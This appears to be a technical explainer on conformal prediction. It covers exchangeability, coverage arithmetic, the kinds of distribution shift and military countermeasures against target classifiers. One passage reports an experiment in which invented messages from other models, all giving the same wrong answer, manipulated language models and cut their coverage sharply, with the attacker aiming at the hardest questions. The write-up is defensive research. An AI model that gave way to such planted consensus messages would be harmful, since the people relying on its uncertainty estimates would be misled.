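# How adaptive opponents break the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction

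## What does split conformal prediction guarantee, and why does it need exchangeability?

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a set of labels and lets the designer choose in advance how often the set will contain the true one. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s onwards. Given a blurred photograph of a vehicle, an ordinary classifier might output "tank"; with conformal prediction added, the output might be "tank or armoured carrier". The chosen rate, often 90%, holds for any classifier and any distribution of images if the calibration data (the labelled examples used to set the method's threshold) and the field data (the inputs the classifier receives in use) are exchangeable. Data are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In war this condition fails because the other side repaints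 its vehicles, changes its radio emissions and sends different equipment forward, partly in response to the classifier.

The classifier typically runs on a vehicle, an aircraft or a radio receiver, where nobody can retrain it on the spot, but it must still report how uncertain it is. Its own probabilities are a poor guide because a neural network can be wrong with high confidence. Designers choose conformal prediction because it needs only one stored threshold and one comparison per label, with no retraining. *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, 2024) builds prediction sets with a user-defined error rate for target recognition in synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from echoes collected along a flight path. Little measured data was available for training and calibration, as is common in this field. *Conformal Safety Monitoring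 for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics to set the alarm level at which a test pilot should abort a manoeuvre. The team, from Stanford University and the US Air Force, calibrated the alarm on 50 simulated flights that had become unsafe.

### The algorithm and its two common scores

The original method, now called full conformal prediction, retrains the model for every candidate label of every new input, which takes too much computation for most fielded hardware. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) treats the split version as a special case in which the model is trained only once, on data kept apart from the calibration data.

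1. Train the classifier and choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate label fits an input. Fix both before touching the calibration data.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples, using its true label.
3. Sort the n scores and store the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up, α is the error rate that the designer will tolerate, and 1−α is the nominal coverage.
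4. For each field input, compute the score of every possible label and return all labels that score at or below the threshold. These labels form the prediction set.

Suppose a vehicle classifier has four labels: car, truck, armoured carrier and tank. Its designer has 99 labelled images not used in training and sets α to 0.1. Then (n+1)(1−α) is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores.

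The simplest score, called LAC (least ambiguous classifier), is one minus the classifier's probability for the label. If the 90th smallest LAC score is 0.85, the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For a field image with probabilities of 0.62 for tank, 0.25 for carrier, 0.09 for truck and 0.04 for car, the set is {tank, carrier}.

The other common score is APS, for adaptive prediction sets. A label's APS score is its probability plus the probabilities of all labels ranked as more probable. For the same image, the APS scores are 0.62 for tank, 0.87 for carrier, 0.96 for truck and 1.00 for car. The threshold must also be computed from APS scores, so it will differ from the earlier one. If it is 0.97, the set is {tank, carrier, truck}. Under this rule, an image that the classifier labels "tank" with probability 0.98 gets an empty set, because even the top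 label scores above 0.97. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid this by also including the first label whose score reaches the threshold, which makes the sets somewhat larger.

LAC gives the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that it tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. Their preferred remedy is APS, which uses the probabilities of all the labels. The coverage guarantee holds for both scores. Even a score made of random noise would reach 90% coverage, though the sets would be random collections of labels, large enough to contain the true one nine times in ten. A poor classifier therefore makes the sets larger but does not change coverage.

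### The proof, and the line that an opponent can break

Coverage is the share of inputs whose prediction set contains the true label. To prove that it reaches 90% in the running example, we let S₁ to S₉₉ be the calibration scores and S₁₀₀ be the score of the next field image with its true label. S₁₀₀ can't be computed in the field because the true label is unknown, but the proof depends only on its rank. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

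1. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when S₁₀₀ is at or below the threshold, the 90th smallest of S₁ to S₉₉.
2. That happens exactly when S₁₀₀ is among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores. If it lies below the threshold, at most 89 calibration scores are smaller, so its rank is 90 or better; if it lies above, at least 90 are smaller, so its rank is 91 or worse.
3. *Exchangeability enters here.* Since every ordering of the 100 examples is equally likely, S₁₀₀ is equally likely to have each of the 100 ranks.
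4. Ninety of the 100 ranks lead to coverage, so the probability of coverage is 90/100.

For general n, the same count gives a coverage probability of k/(n+1), which is never below 1−α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can only increase coverage. The algorithm uses n+1 because the threshold must account for the field input, which is ranked alongside the n calibration examples.

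Lines 1, 2 and 4 are arithmetic and hold for any 100 numbers. Only line 3 makes assumptions about the world. If something makes field images harder than calibration images, S₁₀₀ lands in ranks 91 to 100 more often than one time in ten. If it lands there three times in ten, coverage is 70%, which is 20 percentage points below the nominal level. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) call this difference the coverage gap in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*.

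The designer can also break line 3 without an opponent. The argument requires the score to be a fixed function, applied the same way to all 100 examples. Suppose the designer tries two classifiers on the 99 calibration images and keeps the one with the lower error. The images are still exchangeable, but the designer has chosen the score for how well it does on those 99, and the hundredth had no part in the choice. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a similar case to show how the guarantee fails even on exchangeable data. The designer can avoid this by tuning on the training data, or on a third portion set aside for it.

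### Exchangeable is weaker than independent and identically distributed

Statisticians more often assume that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is drawn independently from the same distribution. I.i.d. data are always exchangeable, but the coverage guarantee also holds for data that are not i.i.d., as long as they are exchangeable.

The guarantee holds for data that are exchangeable even if they are not independent. For example, if 100 images come from a single day of trials and the weather is unknown beforehand, the images are not independent, because a first image blurred by rain makes the second more likely to be blurred. They are still exchangeable if nothing else distinguishes early images from late ones, because the rain affects all 100 alike. Images drawn without replacement from a finite archive are also dependent, because each draw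 changes what remains, but they are exchangeable because every order of drawing is equally likely.

Suppose the 99 calibration images come from Monday and the field image from Tuesday, with each day's weather drawn separately from the same climate. Each image, taken alone, has the same distribution, but the 100 images are not exchangeable, because the calibration images share one day's weather and the field image has its own. The calibration set samples the weather only once, however many images it contains. In the extreme case where weather alone determines how hard an image is, Tuesday's image scores above all of Monday's about half the time, and coverage drops towards 50% even though no one has acted with hostile intent.

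The same reasoning explains why laboratory tests of the method nearly always produce the nominal coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking an implementation by repeatedly splitting one dataset at random into calibration and validation parts. This is a sound check of the code, but the random split makes the two parts exchangeable, whatever process produced the dataset. Coverage of 90% in such a test is therefore no evidence that next month's field data will resemble the calibration data.

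### How far one calibration set can stray from 90%

The probability in the proof is an average over random draws of both the field image and the calibration set. A deployed system has only one calibration set. If that set happens to produce a threshold that is too low, coverage stays below 90% for as long as the threshold is in use, even if exchangeability holds.

Vovk (2012) worked out the exact size of this effect, in binomial form, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. If the data are i.i.d. and no scores tie, each score can be replaced by the share of all possible field images that score at or below it. The 99 calibration scores then become independent random numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the transformed threshold is the system's true coverage. True coverage is therefore the 90th smallest of 99 uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(90,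 10) distribution. In general, when the threshold is the kth smallest of n calibration scores, true coverage follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, as here, the mean is 1−α and the variance is α(1−α)/(n+2).

With 99 calibration images, the variance of the true coverage is 0.09/101, so the standard deviation is 3.0 percentage points. About 6% of calibration sets of this size give a true coverage below 85%. With 999 images, the distribution is Beta(900, 100), the standard deviation falls to 0.95 points, and true coverage is almost never below 85%. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. At that size, roughly 96% of calibration sets give a true coverage between 88% and 92%, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024), a biological application where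 the same formula holds. The standard deviation is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so cutting it to a third takes about nine times as many labelled images.

The coverage guarantee fixes the mean of the Beta distribution but does not control its lower tail. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes this distinction explicit and measures departures from i.i.d. data against the Beta distribution. A designer who wants to make low coverage less likely can use a higher score as the threshold. With 99 images, using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives a true coverage of at least 90% for about 97 calibration sets in 100. Average coverage then rises to 95%, and the prediction sets get larger.

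These results require a stronger assumption than the basic guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the Beta law for i.i.d. data and warn that under exchangeability alone, coverage given the calibration set need not concentrate near the nominal level as n grows. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) studies the coverage a user observes by counting how many inputs in a batch were covered. If the calibration examples and the entire batch are jointly exchangeable, the distribution of that count depends only on α and n.

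Measuring coverage on a finite number of labelled images adds more random variation. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the result follows a beta-binomial distribution, because the true coverage is random and so is the number of test images whose prediction sets contain the correct label. In the running example, testing on 100 fresh images raises the standard deviation from 3.0 to 4.2 percentage points. A measured coverage of 85% is therefore no sign of a broken assumption, but 70% is almost five standard deviations below the mean, too far for bad luck to be a serious explanation.

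### The smallest usable calibration set

Higher coverage requires more calibration examples to get a finite threshold. For 99% coverage, α is 0.01 and k is ⌈0.99(n+1)⌉. With n = 99, k is 99, so the threshold is the largest of the 99 scores. With n = 98, k is ⌈98.01⌉ = 99, but there are only 98 scores, so the algorithm sets the threshold to infinity and returns all four labels for every image. This satisfies the guarantee but gives no information about the image. A finite threshold requires n to be at least 1/α − 1, which means 9 examples for 90% coverage, 99 for 99%, and 999 for 99.9%. For the same reason, with 50 unsafe flights, Feldman and colleagues cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/51, or about 2%, unless the alarm always sounds.

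With only 99 calibration images, the minimum for 99% coverage, the threshold depends on a single image, the one with the worst score. One mislabelled photograph can raise the threshold so far that the prediction sets include almost every label. True coverage follows a Beta(99, 1) distribution, so there is a 5% chance that it falls below 97%, which means the system misses the true label more than three times as often as the designer intended. Radar programmes with few measured images of each target will reach this limit early. Simulated images are the obvious way to make up the number, but they help only to the extent that they are exchangeable with real ones.

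### Coverage is an average, and averages hide failures

A nominal coverage of 90% applies to all inputs taken together and is not guaranteed for any particular class or input, or for a subgroup the user chooses.

A military user rarely cares about all classes equally, and average coverage can hide poor coverage of one class. It weights the coverage within each class by that class's share of the inputs. If tanks make up 10% of the vehicles in view, a system that covers every car, truck and carrier but no tanks has 90% coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates give the same arithmetic for two groups of people, and Vovk gives a milder example in which an average error rate of 5% hides a rate of 10% for men and 0% for women. A rare class whose images are hard to recognise is likely to be undercovered, because its members have high scores but are too few to raise the common threshold. Calibrating separately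 for each class makes the guarantee hold for each class, but it needs about 1/α calibration examples of every class, and a label with fewer examples ends up in every prediction set.

No method can guarantee useful coverage at each individual input for every possible distribution of the data. Vovk proves a version of this result, as do Angelopoulos and colleagues. Suppose a method did achieve 90% coverage at every input under every distribution, and that inputs, like photographs, practically never repeat. For any image and any label, say "car", there is a distribution almost identical to the real one in which a minute fraction of inputs consists of exactly that image, correctly labelled "car". A calibration set of any realistic size would almost certainly look the same under both distributions. Since the method has to work under both, it must include "car" in the set for that image at least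 90% of the time, and by the same reasoning it must include each of the other labels equally often. With four labels, the average set would hold at least 3.6 of them. An operator therefore cannot take a set such as {tank, carrier} to mean there is a 90% chance that this particular vehicle is one of the two.

Subgroups lie between these cases. A designer who decides beforehand to treat day, dusk and night separately can compute a threshold for each and get 90% coverage in all three, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show, given enough calibration images in each. Groups the designer didn't specify beforehand have no such guarantee. Suppose the designer computed only one threshold, 10% of the calibration images were taken at dusk, and coverage at dusk is 60%. If coverage is 93.3% during the rest of the day, the average is still 90%, and a test on randomly chosen images would not reveal the problem.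 But if an opponent moves vehicles only at dusk, coverage falls to 60%.

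## Which changes by an opponent break exchangeability?

An opponent can break exchangeability by changing different parts of the data's distribution. Moving vehicles only at dusk changes the lighting but not the vehicles. Draping a tank in canvas changes how it looks, and sending trucks instead of tanks changes which vehicles are present. The part that changes helps determine whether the designer can correct the threshold from unlabelled field data or needs new labelled examples.

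### Covariate shift, label shift and appearance shift

Call the distribution of the calibration data P and that of the field data Q. Examples that are independent of one another are exchangeable exactly when P and Q are the same. With x for an input and y for its true label, either distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) is how often image x occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability that a vehicle in that image belongs to class y. P(y) is the share of all vehicles that belong to class y, and P(x | y) is how often image x occurs among images of that class.

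| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | What the designer needs to correct the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The probability of each label given the input | Unlabelled field data |
| Label shift | The shares of the classes | The inputs that each class produces | The new class shares |
| Appearance shift | The inputs that at least one class produces | Possibly nothing | Labelled examples of the new appearance |

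*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman et al., 2025) describes an earlier correction for covariate shift, in which the designer weights each calibration score by Q(x)/P(x), the ratio of the input's density in the field to its density in the calibration data. Suppose 10% of the calibration images and all of the field images show dusk. The ratio is 10 for dusk images and 0 for all others, so only the dusk images count towards the threshold, and coverage returns to 90%. Estimating the ratio requires a sample of field inputs but no labels. The calibration data must also include the kinds of images that appear in the field. If the vehicles move at night and the calibration set has no night images, the ratio for night images is infinite and there are no night scores to weight.

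Covariate shift and appearance shift overlap. At dusk, images of every class are darker, so P(x | y) changes too. This is still covariate shift, and the weights still work, as long as a given image is as likely to show a tank as it was in calibration.

Label shift changes P(y | x), the probability of each class given the image, unless every image identifies its class with certainty. Suppose 30% of the vehicles are trucks and 10% are tanks, and one in five images of each shows the same blurred shape, which no other vehicle produces. A blurred shape is then a tank with probability 10/40, or 25%. If the opponent switches to 10% trucks and 30% tanks, that probability rises to 75%, even though each type of vehicle looks the same as before.

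### Where military changes fall

New routes or terrain come closest to covariate shift. In May 1940 the German army sent seven of its ten armoured divisions through the Ardennes, wooded hills that French commanders had thought unsuitable for a fast advance by tanks. If every type of vehicle had moved into the woods in its old proportion, only the frequency of wooded backgrounds would have risen. But the Germans concentrated their tanks there, so a dark shape between the trees became more likely to be a tank. An army that changes its route for a reason will often also change the mix of vehicles it sends, and then the weights for covariate shift are wrong.

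A change in the mix of vehicles is label shift if each type looks the same as before. In 2024 and 2025, after heavy losses of armour, Russian units in Ukraine increasingly attacked in civilian cars and buggies and on motorcycles. Wang and colleagues describe such field data as a mixture, Q = Σ λₖPₖ, where Pₖ is the distribution of subpopulation k and λₖ is its share in the field. In label shift, the subpopulations are the classes. Coverage falls if the field contains more of the hard subpopulations and rises above the nominal level if it contains more of the easy ones. Motorcycles are a worse problem for the four-label vehicle classifier because it has no label for them. Its prediction sets can never contain the correct label, so coverage of motorcycles is zero at any threshold.

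Decoys raise the same difficulty. In 2022 Ukraine set out wooden replicas of HIMARS rocket launchers, which, according to Ukrainian officials, drew Russian cruise missiles. If "decoy" is one of the labels and the calibration data include decoys, building more of them is label shift and building better ones is appearance shift. If there is no such label, coverage on decoys is zero, or isn't measured at all if the evaluators leave them out of the count. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, distinguishes concealment, which causes missed targets, from deception, which causes false alarms that take up human analysts' time. Coverage was designed to measure missed labels, so it could still be 90% on real vehicles when a force has more false alarms than it can handle.

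Camouflage nets are an example of appearance shift, because they make a class produce inputs that it did not produce before. Armies used them widely in the First World War to hide guns from aerial photography. A more recent example is the "turtle tank" of 2024, a Russian tank under a sheet-metal shell that makes it look like a shed. Adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to make a classifier err, also cause appearance shift. Zhang and colleagues studied computed patterns meant to hide objects and concluded that they threaten American military systems less than academic research implies, because the opponent needs to know a good deal about the model and ordinary methods are often cheaper and work better. If that is right, paint and netting will reduce coverage more in practice than computed patterns will, though the team left decoys to later work.

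Emitters offer the same choices in another medium:

- **Reserved radar modes.** Armed forces keep some waveforms unused in peacetime so that nobody can record them. These rarely become public, but Israeli pilots met something with the same effect in October 1973. The SA-6 missile batteries of Egypt and Syria guided their missiles with a continuous-wave signal that Israeli warning equipment was not built to recognise. A new waveform is appearance shift if the emitter is on the list of labels, and a missing label if it is not.
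- **Lower transmit power.** In the Second World War British engineers developed an attenuator, codenamed Vixen, to turn down an aircraft's radar as it closed on a surfaced submarine, so that the submarine's warning receiver would not register a growing signal. If all emitters became weaker alike, a faint signal would be as likely as before to come from any of them, and the change would be covariate shift. When one type alone turns its power down, faint signals become more likely to come from that type, and P(y | x) changes.
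- **Frequency hopping.** American units used SINCGARS radios, which jump between frequencies many times a second, in the 1991 Gulf War. A classifier calibrated on the same radios at a fixed frequency would receive short fragments where it used to receive a steady signal. That is appearance shift.

### A tank that looks like a truck

Before the second battle of El Alamein in 1942, the British Eighth Army hid tanks under "Sunshields", canvas covers on frames that made them look like trucks from the air. It left dummy tanks where the real ones had stood. The covers changed the probability of the label *given the image*, because an image that looked like a truck could now show a tank. Covariate shift requires that probability to stay fixed, so the covers are not covariate shift, even though they changed the inputs and left each tank's label the same.

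Suppose that 30% of vehicles are trucks and 10% are tanks, as before, and that in the calibration data every truck and no tank has a truck's outline. An image with that outline then has zero probability of showing a tank. Now the opponent puts covers on half the tanks, which gives them a truck's outline too. Out of every 100 vehicles, 30 trucks and 5 tanks have the outline, so the same image now shows a tank with probability 5/35, or about 14%.

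Weighting the calibration images to correct for covariate shift does not help here. The designer would find 35 truck outlines per 100 images, up from 30, and would weight each calibration image of a truck by 35/30 and each one of a bare tank by 5/10. No calibration image shows a tank under canvas, so no weights can bring in the high scores that covered tanks produce. If the classifier does worse on bare tanks than on trucks, the weighting even lowers the threshold, because it halves the influence of bare tanks.

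Nothing in the calibration data looks like the turtle tank, but a trained analyst would recognise it at once as a tank. P("tank" | x) is therefore arguably fixed at one, which would make the change formally a covariate shift. This does not help the designer, because the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is infinite for an image that never occurs in calibration.

Which changes break exchangeability also depends on the sensor. Canvas that makes a tank look like a truck to a camera may not hide it from radar, and a classifier that uses both would then receive a truck's outline with a tank's radar echo. That combination may be new, but it no longer misleads the classifier. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors for a similar reason.

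### Camouflage that leaves the guarantee standing

Hostile intent does not by itself break exchangeability. If 30% of the opponent's vehicles of each type have nets in the calibration data, and 30% have the same nets in the field, the data are exchangeable and coverage is 90%. The nets still make the prediction sets larger, and coverage may be lower for netted vehicles than for bare ones. Exchangeability does break if analysts discard the netted vehicles they cannot identify, because the calibration set will then contain a smaller share of netted vehicles than the field does, and they will be easier to identify.

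The same holds for an opponent with a fixed set of tactics. Suppose each vehicle appears bare with probability 60%, under a net with probability 30% and behind smoke with probability 10%, both in calibration and in the field. If coverage is 97%, 85% and 63% in these three conditions, the average is 90%. An opponent who notices that smoke works best and uses nothing else lowers coverage to 63%, and can lower it further only with a new tactic. A cautious designer can therefore calibrate on the worst condition alone and accept larger prediction sets in the others.

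This reasoning assumes that the opponent chooses a new move at random for each vehicle. If a commander instead picks one move for a whole campaign, coverage still averages 90% over many campaigns but may be 63% throughout the current one. A calibration set gathered in a single campaign contains only one of these choices.

Some changes break exchangeability of the data without affecting coverage. Suppose a model gives a truck probabilities of 0.70 for truck, 0.20 for car, 0.06 for carrier and 0.04 for tank, and new paint swaps the values for car and carrier. With a threshold that admits every label with probability at least 0.15, the prediction set changes from {truck, car} to {truck, carrier}. Coverage stays the same because the true label's score does not change, but the difference might matter a great deal to an officer deciding whether to fire.

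Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, prove that the coverage gap equals the share of inputs whose true-label score rises from below the threshold to above it, minus the share whose score falls from above to below. With a threshold of 0.85, a score that rises from 0.10 to 0.80 doesn't affect coverage. They tested this on language models answering multiple-choice questions. They computed the threshold while each model answered alone, then showed the models invented messages in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. In one run, the correct answer dropped out of the prediction set for 19.8% of questions and entered it for 3.2%, so coverage fell by 16.6 points.

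In that experiment, the messages changed the score the model gave to a question without changing the question, so Hu and Su deny that this is covariate shift. A target classifier that uses reports from neighbouring sensors is vulnerable in the same way, because a false report can change the score of an unaltered image. If the designer counts the reports as part of the input, a false report is an ordinary change in the inputs, but the calibration data still have to contain false reports.

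Recording the same radar repeatedly does not change average coverage, but it concentrates the errors on particular radars. Suppose the designer calibrates on one recording from each of many radars, and in the field a receiver records one new radar 50 times. Each field recording, taken alone, is exchangeable with the calibration data and has a 90% chance of coverage. But the 50 recordings resemble one another, and in the extreme case all get the same score. Then nine radars in ten are covered every time and the tenth is never covered, so a pilot cannot correct a miss by looking at the same radar again. Over 20 such radars with 50 recordings each, the standard deviation of measured coverage is 6.7 percentage points, compared with 0.95 points for 1,000 independent recordings.

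### How hostile change differs from weather and sensor drift

Rain, dust and an ageing lens also make field data differ from calibration data, but they occur regardless of how well the classifier handles them. A designer can collect images through a full year of weather, and can check a drifting sensor against friendly vehicles parked at known positions. With an opponent, Q depends on the classifier and perhaps on the threshold, and the designer cannot collect examples of choices the opponent has not yet made.

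An opponent can also choose which inputs to attack. In one of Hu and Su's tests, the attacker had no access to the target system or the correct answers, but used a separate model of similar quality to pick the tenth of the questions likely to be hardest. Coverage on those questions fell by 36 percentage points, compared with 14 when the attacker picked a tenth at random. Average coverage across all questions fell by less than 4 points because the attack affected so few of them. The test used exam questions, but an army could use the same method against vehicle recognition, because it requires only a rough idea of which inputs are hard, and any army knows that its vehicles are harder to recognise at dusk or behind trees.

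An opponent can also wait, which is perhaps the most awkward difference. By 1942 British and German engineers had both found that strips of foil, cut to suit a radar's wavelength, would fill its screen with false echoes. Both sides held the foil back for fear that the other would copy it. The Royal Air Force first used it over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, and German radar operators could no longer pick out the bombers. Peacetime checks on a classifier can't detect the effect of a method that an opponent is holding back. Until the opponent uses it, field data remain exchangeable with the calibration data, and every test shows the nominal coverage.

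The contest between aircraft and submarines went through several such rounds. In 1942 British aircraft were finding surfaced U-boats at night with radar at a wavelength of about 1.5 metres. That summer the German navy began to fit Metox, a receiver that warned crews of the radar signals. Early in 1943 the British introduced 10-centimetre radar, which Metox could not detect. German engineers had recovered a 10-centimetre set from a bomber that came down near Rotterdam in February, but the navy came to suspect that Metox's own emissions were giving away the boats' positions. A receiver for the new band reached the fleet only in the autumn. A coverage figure would not have shown the failure, because coverage is measured only on the inputs that a classifier receives.

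Zhang and colleagues conclude from the electronic warfare of those years that such contests are decided by how quickly a side notices that the enemy has defeated a device, withdraws it and issues another. For AI systems, they estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and distributing new software takes hours. The time to notice the problem is "highly variable" and depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. A new conformal threshold is a single number and quick to send out, but collecting the thousand or so labelled examples of the new appearance takes longer.

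### What American policy requires

The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 called for measures to ensure that autonomous weapons work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries". The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds that these adversaries will be "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive's definition of failure includes the effects of jamming, spoofing and decoys. Scharre (2023) points out that the department also replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which he considers a softer requirement.

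The directive requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram an AI system on new input data. Before weapons that need senior approval enter service, they must have a regime for monitoring changes in data inputs. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if the expected countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. These rules are relevant to changes by an opponent, but the directive contains no coverage target or statistical condition such as exchangeability.

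The word "expected" is the weak point, because testers can't anticipate everything the real enemy will do. They can have a friendly unit play the enemy, but a designer who calibrates on those trials gets a guarantee only against that unit's tactics, which will not include a waveform that the real enemy has never transmitted. Monitoring is meant to catch the rest, after the change has begun. The directive also does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a classifier on a reconnaissance drone, even if the classifier's output later guides a strike.

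On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. Annual review could help the rules keep up with new countermeasures. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense with concerns about a rapid update and asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding or shortens testing (Gallego, 2026).

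## How much coverage can a broken assumption cost?

The threshold is a stored number, so coverage in the field depends only on where the scores of the true labels fall relative to it. For a threshold q,

field coverage = F_Q(q),

where F_Q(q) is the share of field inputs whose true label scores q or less. This is exact for any classifier and any kind of change, because the prediction set contains every label that scores at or below q. As Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, point out, covariate shift, label shift and all other shifts affect coverage only through the distribution of these scores. If F_P(q) is the same share under the calibration distribution, the loss is F_P(q) − F_Q(q), and *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) takes the size of this difference as its coverage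 gap.

The examples below use the four-label vehicle classifier with LAC scores and a threshold of 0.85, so the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. We assume that, with this calibration set, the classifier covers exactly 90% of vehicles before the opponent changes anything.

### Only crossings of the threshold count

Suppose a trials unit photographs the same 1,000 vehicles twice, once bare and once under nets, and computes the score of the true label each time. The vehicles fall into four groups:

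- 780 score at or below the threshold both times.
- 120 score at or below it when bare and above it under nets.
- 30 score above it when bare and at or below it under nets.
- 70 score above it both times.

Coverage is (780 + 120)/1,000 = 90% for the bare vehicles and (780 + 30)/1,000 = 81% for the netted ones. The 780 cancel in the subtraction, and the loss is 12% − 3% = 9 points. With S₀ for the score before the change and S₁ for the score after it, the general form is the crossing identity of Hu and Su:

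F_P(q) − F_Q(q) = Pr(S₀ ≤ q < S₁) − Pr(S₁ ≤ q < S₀)

The identity holds whichever way scores move, even when the field vehicles are not the ones in the calibration data. Any pairing of calibration scores with field scores gives the same net loss, although the two shares depend on the pairing.

At 90% coverage, the prediction sets contain the correct label for 90% of vehicles and miss it for the other 10%. A change in the vehicles can therefore lower coverage by up to 90 points but raise it by at most 10. If new paint hides 10% of all vehicles, each of them previously covered, and happens to expose all of the 10% that the classifier used to miss, coverage stays at 90%, but the system misses entirely different vehicles.

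### A limit from the size of the shift

Designers rarely have both scores for the same vehicle. They can still limit the loss if they know how different the two distributions are. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event A:

d_TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same values. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) equivalently defines it as the smallest share of examples that someone would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other.

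The distance between the two score distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. One such event is that the true label scores at or below q, so the loss of coverage cannot exceed this distance. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) proves the bound this way for a fixed threshold and then averages over calibration sets. If the distance is at most δ, field coverage is at least 1 − α − δ. The field example must be independent of the calibration data, but the opponent may choose the change by any method.

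The following shares of true-label scores show how the bound compares with the actual loss of coverage, assuming that scores within each band are distributed the same way before and after the change.

| Score of the true label | Calibration data | Field data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.40 | 60% | 45% |
| Above 0.40, up to 0.75 | 18% | 20% |
| Above 0.75, up to 0.85 | 12% | 15% |
| Above 0.85 | 10% | 20% |

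Coverage falls from 90% to 80%. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, (15 + 2 + 3 + 10)/2 = 15 points, so the bound allows coverage to fall as low as 75%. The bound is 5 points below the actual coverage because the distance also includes scores that rose but stayed below the threshold.

In practice, coverage can fall much less than the bound allows. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, tests the bound with a threshold calibrated on school mathematics problems. Even on graduate-level science questions, the most distant test data, measured coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum. But the distance alone cannot give a better bound, because an opponent could use all of δ to move covered inputs just above the threshold.

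An observed drop in coverage gives only a lower limit on the shift. Rearranging the bound gives δ ≥ (1 − α) − field coverage, so a designer who measures 80% coverage in the example learns that the distance is at least 0.10. The true distance is 0.15, and a different shift of the same size could lower coverage by 15 points. The drops under Li's strongest attack on network traffic classifiers imply a distance of at least 0.075 for one language model and 0.19 for another. If coverage stays near nominal, the lower limit is close to zero and barely constrains the size of the shift, and a stronger attack might still succeed.

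Measuring δ directly is also hard, and Correia and Louizos call it impractical without knowing the probability densities. Two finite collections of photographs have no image in common, so a naive comparison puts them at distance 1 even if they come from the same distribution. Two samples of finely measured scores have the same problem, even though scores are simpler than photographs.

Correia and Louizos therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far scores move as well as how many move. For scores, it is the area between the curves F_P and F_Q. The coverage gap, averaged over all nominal levels from 0% to 100%, is at most this area times the highest density of the calibration scores. The gap at the one level a designer has chosen can be larger than that average.

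Correia and Louizos also derive a version that needs no field labels. The true label's score is unknown, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all the labels for that image. At a single threshold, coverage is therefore at least the share of prediction sets that contain every label and at most the share that are not empty. If 8% of the field sets contain all four labels and 3% are empty, coverage is between 8% and 97%. They acknowledge that such bounds may be loose without prior knowledge of the shift, and they use theirs mainly as a quantity to minimise when reweighting the calibration data.

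### When the calibration data are themselves mixed

Li's bound compares one calibration distribution with one field distribution. In a long campaign, the opponent may already have changed tactics while the calibration data were coming in. Barber and colleagues allow for this and for dependence between examples. Take the n calibration examples and the field example in order, and swap the field example with calibration example i. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the joint distributions of the n+1 scores before and after the swap, which is zero for exchangeable data. Then

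coverage gap ≤ (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/(n+1)

The proof adapts the ranking argument. An example is extreme if its score is among the largest α(n+1) of the n+1 scores, so at most a share α of the examples can be extreme. The prediction set misses the true label only if the field example is extreme. Without exchangeability, the field example's probability of being extreme can exceed example i's by at most dᵢ, because swapping the two changes the probability of any event by at most dᵢ. Averaging over the n+1 positions shows that the probability of a miss is at most α plus the sum in the formula.

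For independent examples, dᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of calibration example i and the field example. A swap disturbs two positions, and both examples can stay the same with probability (1 − d)², so the bound is 1 − (1 − d)² = 2d − d². If all 99 calibration images come from one distribution at a distance of 0.1 from the field, the bound on lost coverage is 0.19 × 99/100, or 18.8 points. In this simple case, comparing the two distributions directly gives a tighter bound of 10 points.

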